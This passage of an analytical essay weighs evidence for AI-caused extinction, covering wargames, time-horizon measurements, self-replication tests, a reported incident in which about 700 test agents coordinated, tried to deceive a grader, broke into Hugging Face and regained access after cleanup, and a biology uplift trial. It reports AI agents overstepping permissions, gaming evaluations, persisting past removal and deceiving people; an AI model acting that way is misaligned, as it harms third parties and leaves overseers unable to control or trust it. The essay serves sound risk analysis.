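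The rates of tactical use are harder to dismiss. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cannot be sure that the deadlines caused this, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests the effect of pressure more directly than Payne's deadlines do, by adding sentences that increase the pressure on the decision-maker. It covers the spread and control of nuclear weapons as well as escalation, and warns that its results are not evidence that any model is fit to make nuclear decisions.

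One objection to all these experiments is that the models may treat a simulation as a game. Someone who drops an atomic bomb in a board game has not shown a willingness to kill. The bluffing in Payne's games is especially weak evidence of misalignment, because the rules allowed it and a good player would do it. GPT-5.2 described its expanded nuclear campaign as "strictly limited to military targets", which could reflect some concern for civilians or could just be an imitation of how a national leader would talk.

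The objection weakens the evidence but does not make it worthless. An army that used a language model for advice would also describe the crisis to it in text, and the model might be unable to distinguish a real crisis from a simulated one. A model that mistook a real war for an exercise could do enormous harm without having harmful aims. A more basic limitation for the combined argument is that the models were mostly pursuing aims the researchers had given them. The experiments show that some models will choose mass death in a simulation when it serves an assigned aim, but they do not show that a model would develop an aim of its own that mass death would serve.

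### What should change people's minds

Of the four claims, only the one about unintended aims has plenty of direct evidence. There is some direct evidence of power-seeking, if exceeding permissions counts, but the idea that a system would seek enough power to disempower humanity is an extrapolation from the instrumental argument. The evidence that systems would accept mass death comes from simulations and from systems that were assigned their aims. None of these studies provides direct evidence of an aim of extinction. Even Gemini's all-out war was a move in a conflict between two states. The claim that an AI system would deliberately kill everyone therefore relies on an argument about what would be useful to a system much more powerful than any that researchers have tested.

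Sceptics such as Thorstad should worry more if AI agents given ordinary tasks repeatedly gathered resources or resisted correction when the task did not call for it, especially if the agents knew this would hurt people and kept doing it after developers had tried to train it away. They should worry even more if this behaviour became more common as models improved. A single dramatic case in a test designed to provoke the behaviour should worry them much less.

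People who expect advanced AI to have harmful aims should become less worried if increasingly capable agents repeatedly declined real chances to take control of valuable systems when they believed nobody was watching. It would also help if researchers could examine a model's internal workings and confirm that it was not just waiting for a better chance. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that good behaviour from weak systems proves little, since a weak system that wanted power would have reason to behave well. But they should then say how capable a system would have to be before its good behaviour counted as evidence against their view.

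If Tarsney is right, the most informative test would offer a system a good chance of near-absolute power. Nobody could safely run that test for real, and a capable system might recognise a simulated version as a test.

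## Whether AI can act for long without people

Autonomy, the second condition of the combined argument, covers several abilities, and a system might have some without the others. A system that can write software for days may be unable to rent a computer in its own name, and programming skill alone cannot replace a burnt-out transformer. The table gives the best evidence for each ability as of November 2026.

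| Ability | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| Completing long tasks | Models finish many software tasks that take a skilled person hours, and agents have kept up a real cyberattack for days |
| Obtaining money and computing power | Agents have used other people's computers without permission, but have set up lasting copies of themselves only in simplified tests, and not reliably |
| Continuing after attempts to stop it | Agents resumed after a partial clean-up, but stopped when their developer switched them off |
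| Coordinating copies | About 700 agents joined one real attack |
| Acting physically | Robots do many jobs, in places that people run and repair |
| Surviving without human maintenance | Nobody has shown this, even in a test |

### Tasks that take a person hours

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its best-known figure is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. METR has specialists do most of the tasks, runs each model on every task six times, and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t and the model's horizon is h, the curve has the form

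P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

Suppose that β is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours. The model would then have an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% ones, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. For a system acting against people, horizons at higher success rates may matter more, since a mistake that a supervisor would normally correct could reveal its plan.

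A 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task a model can do, not how long it can act alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Solving a thousand one-hour problems does not count as a thousand-hour task, because the later problems do not depend on the earlier ones.

The horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

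To find the task length at which a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the highest horizons depend heavily on estimates of how long a person would take.

Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model's horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.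 This makes the early growth in horizons less impressive than it looked, but it doesn't diminish the growth since they passed half an hour.

The bigger difficulty is that METR's tasks are simpler and more controlled than real situations. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses limits that METR acknowledges: a computer scores every task, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes or involve scarce resources. An AI system trying to take control from people would have opponents and could not count on a second try.

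METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on some abilities is still exponential but that models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

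Evidence from inside AI companies is mixed too. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Yet METR found in an 11-week study that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These findings are compatible because Anthropic's researchers were still in control and used the models largely as assistants, and a model can make its users much faster long before it can work without them. However, METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

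### Money, computing power and copies

A system that runs only on its developer's computers stops when the developer turns it off. To avoid this, it would need to copy itself elsewhere and buy or steal the computing power to run. Large models need expensive chips, which limits where a copy could hide.

In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests to measure the skills involved. The tests cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), running the copy on another computer and keeping it running there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions were counted. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but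 they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

In December 2025 the Institute reported that the best models succeeded on about 60% of its self-replication tests, up from 5% in 2023. It still did not think the models could replicate in the real world, because they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. The tests mostly measure those steps one at a time, in simplified settings.

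If a system needed five steps and had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. If 50 copies each made an independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 98%. Real attempts would not be independent, since one good defence could stop every copy and the first failures might alert the defenders. But copies that shared what they learned, as a large group of agents did in July 2026, could do better than this arithmetic suggests.

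### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use flaws in software. An agent proves that it has broken into a program by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

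OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May, when an agent in training left a note on a shared software service asking others for a missing file. More agents found the service and left their own notes. By early July they were using it so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The people in charge of the response did not yet understand why the messages mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.

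Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the following week for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some on impossible tasks. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks posted a request for help where other agents could see it. About 1,200 agents found this new message board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

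Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read a paper about the test, and they wrote in their reasoning, before acting, that a grader would check their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore spent days trying to deceive this grader, although OpenAI's version of the test did not have one.

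The agents organised the work themselves. One agent with an unusually large budget gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them passed parts of the work on to others. Agents that were running out of budget volunteered, sometimes under pressure, for experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but would give the group information. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, although agents also got in one another's way.

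On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face. The next day the group broke into the company's systems, and more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive was to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group. When one hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems without permission, another ordered it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

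The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped simultaneously. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the agents still attacking it the next day, but others kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI began stopping the tests, linked them to the Hugging Face attack the following day, and had halted all training and use of the research model by 25 July.

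The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, because the investigators had most of the records. Their account of the agents' reasoning is less certain. They had only six days on site and more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts. They caught the model making mistakes and thought it sometimes described the agents too charitably.

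The incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate and keep working for days without human direction. It is also better evidence of power-seeking than earlier experiments. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access because these might be useful to the group. Tarsney and Thorstad disagree about this kind of instrumental reasoning, but here it served the aim of passing a test. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have been willing to cause more serious harm.

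This behaviour was not limited to OpenAI's models. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet during cyber testing. Wijk and colleagues cite its report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

### Whether people could stop the agents

When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents just noted it or waited for it to return. But the group was harder to get rid of. Within days of OpenAI's clean-up in early July, agents had a new message board running. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. None of the agents needed a plan for survival, because later agents could use what earlier ones had left behind.

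Even so, the agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and the company could switch them off once it understood what they were doing, though that took a while. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings. One alert in late June led responders to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, so in ordinary use the agents might not have got nearly as far.

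Bengio and colleagues judged earlier in 2026 that current systems could not cause a loss of control. The July events do not overturn that judgement under their strict definition, since OpenAI stopped the agents less than a week after the alert. A looser definition might cover the days before the alert, when agents were doing things that nobody at the company knew about. The incident does challenge any assumption that a developer will quickly notice such activity.

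The incident also bears on the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares about warnings. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and responded by locking away the research model and delaying its most advanced training runs. That fits Carlsmith's expectation that smaller failures would come first and that people would react to them. But OpenAI also missed signs in May and June, which fits Soares's expectation that people would waste their warnings. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks this might be the last major warning we get. That could be true if later agents are better at hiding what they do, but the agents in July were trying to fool an automated grader and made little effort to hide from people.

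### Power, chips and repair

All these agents relied on a working electricity grid and on people to maintain the machines. RAND's researchers consider the ability to operate without people necessary for extinction. It is also the part of autonomy furthest from anything AI systems have shown.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training a language model on about 16,000 chips. Roughly 78% were due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Only three interruptions needed major intervention by staff, because software handled the rest. A data centre can therefore work around most of its broken parts, at least while it has spares.

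Without people, an AI system would probably lose electricity before it ran out of working chips. Power stations need fuel, operators and repairs, storms bring down lines, and backup generators at a data centre usually have only enough fuel for days. Solar panels and batteries would last longer, but someone or something would have to maintain them too. If a tenth of the working chips failed permanently each year and nobody replaced any, about a third would still work after ten years, and a system can run on far fewer chips than it took to train it.

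Replacing the chips would be harder still. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and those machines need parts and materials from many other firms. To last more than a decade or so without people, an AI system would need to rebuild much of an industrial economy.

This dependence gives a system that values its own survival a strong reason not to kill everyone until it has a replacement for human labour. Until then, it may be safest to cooperate and wait. A system that did not care whether it survived would have no such reason to wait.

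### Robots and hired people

Robots are the obvious replacement for human workers. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, but most repeat a few movements in spaces designed for them, and people install and repair them. Maintaining a power grid requires reaching damaged equipment in unfamiliar places and dealing with unexpected faults. No one has built a power station or a chip factory that robots can maintain by themselves. Better AI could improve the software that controls robots fairly quickly, but factories would still have to make the robots in large numbers, and people would see that happening.

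An AI system could start by relying on people instead. When OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 in 2023, outside testers had the model ask a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. A researcher helped the model with the task, so the test showed that it could deceive someone, but not that it could act independently. In July 2026, agents asked for access to private datasets on Hugging Face, and a few requests succeeded. One agent also used a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to the company's code.

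Those are small jobs, and a larger workforce would mean more people who might become suspicious. But an AI system would not have to recruit the people it depends on most, such as the engineers who run the electricity grid. They would keep it running for everyone else without knowing that a hostile system was also using the power. P(B given A) in the chain rule therefore depends partly on how long the attack would take. If it took a week, the system could rely on an economy that people still maintained, but if the system had to hunt down scattered survivors for years, it would have to do that maintenance itself.

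## Whether an AI system could reach such weapons

An AI system with harmful aims that could act for weeks without help would still need to make a weapon or take control of an existing one. Making a weapon takes knowledge, materials, equipment and practical skill, because procedures that look simple on paper often go wrong when inexperienced people try them. Taking control of an existing weapon requires little of this, but its owners guard it.

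Whether an AI system could more easily gain access to existing weapons or have new ones made depends on the type of weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, says AI is unlikely to enable terrorists or other non-state groups to build advanced nuclear weapons soon. For biological weapons, it concludes that AI can meaningfully reduce the information gap that has held attackers back, but that laboratory work, hands-on know-how and materials remain significant barriers. An AI system would therefore probably need access to an existing arsenal to obtain a nuclear weapon, while the main concern with biological weapons is that it could have one made.

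Maas, Matteucci and Cooke also emphasise existing arsenals. They compare two ways that military AI could kill at least a million people. The first is a swarm of armed drones that choose their own targets, which they think is unlikely to kill that many people in the near term because enough drones would be too expensive and hard to produce. The second is the use of AI in or around nuclear forces, which they consider much more dangerous because the warheads already exist.

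Many tests of AI in biology measure only knowledge. Leading models now outperform experts on some of these tests. A high score shows that a model can supply correct information, but not that it could obtain materials or equipment, or that a person following its instructions would succeed.

Even a scenario written to show the dangers of AI may assume that the attackers have much more than knowledge. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which 14 senior leaders and experts discussed a fictional pandemic that killed 60 million people. In the story, an extremist group had used AI tools to engineer the virus, but it was also rich, included trained scientists, and had obtained the materials and equipment it needed. The organisers chose the death toll, so it is not evidence of what AI can do. Their decision to give the group its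 own scientists, instead of having AI replace them, is more informative.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best way to find out whether AI helps with practical skill is to test people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety filters switched off.

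Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Nobody taught them the procedures, so they had to work out what to do and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks.

| Share completing the three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
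|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption before the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people succeeded with AI and five without, a difference too small to mean anything. The low success rate in both groups was more surprising. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

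The detailed results showed signs that AI helped. The researchers divided the tasks after the first into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. On the core task that people found easiest, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the results with starting assumptions to give a range of plausible effects. The model estimates that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would complete a task without AI, the central estimate is that 28% would with AI, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none. But the researchers chose this analysis after the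 trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

The participants' behaviour may explain why the models did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Heavier users of AI did no better on the easiest core task than lighter users. On another task, the models often gave wrong answers, which a novice would struggle to notice. The AI group also lost confidence in the models over the weeks, while the internet group increasingly believed that AI would have helped them.

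### What the trial leaves open

These results are for models from mid-2025. The newest models in the trial came out that August, and METR estimates that the time horizon of the best models on software tasks roughly quadrupled over the following six months. Nobody can convert that into an estimate of how much more they would help with laboratory work. If novices failed because the models gave wrong answers, newer models should help them more. Better answers would help less if the novices lacked manual skill, although a model that could watch them work and correct them might make a difference.

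The trial may also have made the whole job look easier than it is. The researchers provided a working laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. Someone who completed every task would not have shown that they could set up a laboratory or obtain dangerous materials.

But a real attacker might get more help from AI than these novices did. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and they could not practise between sessions or ask an expert for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. The trial shows that a model can score excellently on a knowledge test and still give a novice little practical help, but it does not show that this will remain true.

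The trial provides even less evidence about an AI system acting for itself. People decided what to ask, whether to trust the answers and when to give up, and they did all the physical work. A system pursuing its own plan would make many of those decisions itself, but it would have to find someone or something to do the physical work.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic classify their models

Developers can't wait for a conclusive trial before deciding how to protect a new model, so they set thresholds in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for biological and chemical risk. A model is High if it could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process without human intervention once connected to the necessary equipment.

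OpenAI first treated a product as High in this area in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It did so as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In September 2026, according to the company's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. That rating does not cover biology, which is a separate category.

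Anthropic has separate thresholds for non-novel and novel weapons. A model crosses the non-novel threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons of known kinds. The novel threshold covers models that could help more capable groups create new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a report on the models' abilities and risks), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

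Those two statements are compatible, because a model might save a skilled team much time without enabling it to make anything new. The novel threshold matters more for extinction risk, because history gives little reason to think that a known disease could kill everyone. A model that helped many more people make known weapons could still cause enormous loss of life.

The foreword to the report by Severance and colleagues says Anthropic found that someone with a basic technical background could use its latest model to help develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, it said only that it could no longer rule this out. That is a good reason to take precautions, but the classification does not show that the model could provide such help.

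Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The interval around their estimate is consistent with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success, so their results do not show that Anthropic was too cautious. Both companies judge their own models, and outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish.

### Delegated authority over nuclear weapons

An AI system could gain influence over an existing nuclear arsenal in three ways. A government could give it authority to launch, the system could mislead the people who decide whether to launch, or it could break into the computers they rely on.

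The closest governments have come to delegating nuclear launch decisions to a machine is Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to ensure that it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Армагедон на автопилот*, a Bulgarian version of their essay for War on the Rocks, the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it could not reach the country's leaders, it could pass the authority to launch to a more junior operator. A person therefore still made the launch decision, although the machine helped determine who that person was.

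Schwartz and Horowitz cite two strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs a similar system of its own to deter an attack on Washington. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, includes the opposite argument, that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

A government might also automate its arsenal to make its threats more believable. Opponents have reason to expect a leader who threatens a nuclear strike to back down, because carrying out the threat might be suicidal. Handing the decision to a machine would remove the option of backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on more than 100 serving British MPs and more than 1,000 members of the public. Participants read a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with a nuclear strike if it intervenes.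 Some read that people controlled the strike, and others read that an automated system would launch it.

Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, a summary of the work, reports that members of the public were over 13% more likely to believe the automated threat. The politicians were about 9% more likely to favour backing down from defending Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effect significant but moderate, because many participants did not change their position. A government that wanted to frighten its rivals could still be tempted to automate its threats.

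A system with launch authority already has access to weapons, so the probability of this route depends mainly on whether governments grant that authority. Greater intelligence in AI systems would raise the probability only if it made governments more willing to do so.

### Misleading the people who decide

An AI system that only gives advice could still influence a launch decision by changing what people believe. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. A malfunction caused the alarm, but an AI system with the goal of starting a war could try to create the same impression deliberately.

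The Federation of American Scientists gives several reasons why a future officer might find it harder to disagree with an AI system. People tend to defer to a machine that seems objective, especially when they are short of time. AI also speeds up the stages before a decision so much that leaders may feel they have to act at once. Analysts may be unable to trace how a model reached its conclusion, and those who rely on it for years may lose the skills needed to check it. However, people sometimes ignore a system that is right.

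Requiring human approval reduces the risk from false alarms only to the extent that people reject them. If officers reject 99 out of every 100 false alarms, the risk falls to a hundredth of what it would be with no one checking. If they are rushed and reject only half, the risk falls by half, even though the same number of people must approve each launch.

An AI system that tried to trick leaders into starting a nuclear war would need a crisis in which an attack seemed believable, and the leaders would probably consult other sources first. Those sources would offer less protection if the same system had processed them all. Nobody knows how well human checks would work with modern AI, because leaders have relied on it in few, if any, nuclear crises. Simulated crises, such as Payne's games between language models, do not show whether a president would believe a misleading report.

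Opinions differ about how far AI has already entered nuclear operations. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), say that putting AI into these operations is "taking a back seat" at the US Department of Defense. The department is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though it is also bringing AI into the cyber defence of its nuclear command systems. By contrast, The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the military is increasingly building AI into the systems that predict when an enemy is about to launch, and warns that this could encourage pre-emptive strikes.

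Both accounts may be right. AI can have a small role in nuclear operations and still matter a great deal if leaders use it to judge whether an attack is coming. AI used for general intelligence analysis can also affect a nuclear decision, even if no one classifies it as a nuclear use.

### Intrusion

A system without permission to use a military network might break in, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. That attack provides little evidence about nuclear forces, which have far stronger reasons to isolate their most important systems and keep the details of their defences secret. Because of that secrecy, outsiders cannot reliably estimate how likely such a break-in is.

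Breaking into a computer would not necessarily give an intruder control of a weapon, because governments generally design launch procedures so that several people have to act. The intruder would have to deceive or bypass them too. Intrusion might therefore be most useful for changing the information that people see.

The Federation of American Scientists compares a highly capable AI system with broad permissions to an insider, such as an employee who has passwords and detailed knowledge of how an organisation works. An AI with privileged access to safety-critical systems may not have to break in, so a weaker model inside a military network could be more dangerous than a stronger one outside it.

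### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly addressed delegation. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks describes the agreement as a valuable first step, and ChinaTalk presents it as only a starting point. India told the United Nations in October 2026 that it supports the principle of humans deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

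The American and Chinese presidents discussed military AI again at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent says they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but vaguer, since "involved" could mean anything from making the decision to approving a machine's recommendation. The only account of the agreement cited here is Bessent's.

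At the same summit, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out that they did not set a deadline or commit to a new treaty. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired in February.

Nuclear-armed states have been less willing to accept rules on human control that other countries propose. Pravda.ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that a United Nations resolution in December 2025 called for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, and that no nuclear-armed state supported it. They reportedly objected that its vague wording could restrict military development.

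Such promises are also hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a rival cannot easily see what software is allowed to do or how much attention an officer pays to its advice. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a government might claim to have an automated launch system when it has none, because the bluff alone could make an opponent back down. Other governments might build a real one in response.

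Even if every government kept its commitment to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans, an AI system could still deceive those humans. If it convinced a president that missiles were on their way, the president could order a launch without breaking the commitment. Such commitments make it less likely that a machine will decide alone, but they do little to ensure that people have accurate information and enough time to question it.

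### Why uplift is not access

Uplift and weapons access are answers to different questions. Uplift can be written as a ratio:

uplift = P(person succeeds with AI) / P(person succeeds without AI)

In the chain rule, access is P(C given A and B), the probability that a system which already has harmful aims and autonomy gets hold of a weapon. Uplift measures only what an AI adds to people's abilities, and either figure can be high when the other is low. An AI system that knows exactly as much as a weapons scientist might give that scientist no uplift. A system with authority to launch missiles has access even if it has never helped anyone. A model might greatly help people who already have a laboratory but be unable to get one for itself.

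The two figures also depend on different numbers of people. If AI doubled a tiny chance of success for each of thousands of would-be attackers, the total danger from misuse would roughly double. That could be a serious problem for the police, but doubling a novice's chances doesn't show whether an AI system could complete the same work for its own purposes.

Uplift is good evidence for access when the people in the test contribute only things the system could get by itself. Suppose an AI system made every decision, and novices who followed its instructions exactly completed a harmless version of the whole process, including setting up the laboratory and ordering the materials. The novices would have contributed little except manual labor. A system that could hire similar people, or control suitable robots, would be close to having access. OpenAI's Critical level partly reflects this idea,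 since one way a system can reach it is by completing the process without human intervention.

The trial by Hong and colleagues was very different from an attempt by an autonomous AI system, so its modest result does not rule out access. Such a system would not ask a novice's questions and might hire experts, though experts would be more likely to recognise what they were making and refuse. The trial's participants were also paid volunteers working openly in a laboratory provided for them, and a hostile system could not count on any of these conditions.

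P(C given A and B) has to include every route to a weapon, but some routes add more to the risk of extinction than others. Suppose, for illustration, that a misaligned and autonomous system has a 5% chance of getting a biological weapon made and a 10% chance of causing the use of an existing nuclear arsenal. If RAND is right that a pandemic is the more plausible threat to everyone's survival, someone might put the chance of extinction at 10% after the biological attack and 1% after the nuclear one. The biological route would then add 0.5 percentage points to the extinction risk and the nuclear route only 0.1, even though the system would be twice as likely to cause the nuclear attack.

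## Whether multiplying the stages misleads

The chain rule is sound, but people have to estimate the probabilities, and their estimates may all err in the same direction. Yudkowsky and Soares think people who split an outcome into stages usually end up with far too low a probability, an error they call the multi-stage fallacy. If they are right, the combined argument is especially prone to this error, because it has three conditions and then needs several more steps to reach extinction.

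### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to a little under 2% overall. By the following March, Trump was through four of the six. Multiplying Silver's figures for the two that remained gives 25%, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 74%.

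Trump's success does not show that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a short summary of the idea, accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance, and locates the error in the estimates for the last two stages. A candidate who had survived the first four was probably much stronger than the one Silver had in mind in August, so 50% was too low for those stages.

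Yudkowsky's most important criticism is that forecasters picture the later stages in the world as it looks to them now, without truly assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Even people who know about this mistake struggle to adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one.

Yudkowsky also thinks people shy away from extreme probabilities, so an argument with enough stages will always seem unlikely. To match the markets in March 2016, a forecaster had to give something like 90% and 80% for Trump's last two stages, figures that would have sounded rash without the markets to support them. A sceptic who wants a low answer can get one by listing more stages. Finally, people often forget that an outcome can happen in ways they did not list, though he doesn't think this hurt Silver much.

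Soares argues that multiplying stages makes Carlsmith's 5% estimate misleading. Someone who leans towards 50% at every stage will get about 1.5% from six stages and 12.5% from three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith had also restated his premises positively, as ways for things to go well, but Soares didn't think this solved the problem. Six ways to survive at 50% each give a 98% chance of survival, so leaning towards 50% still produces an optimistic answer. He would like people to also describe survival as a list of things that must all go right, then try to reconcile the two answers.

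### Some long stories really are unlikely

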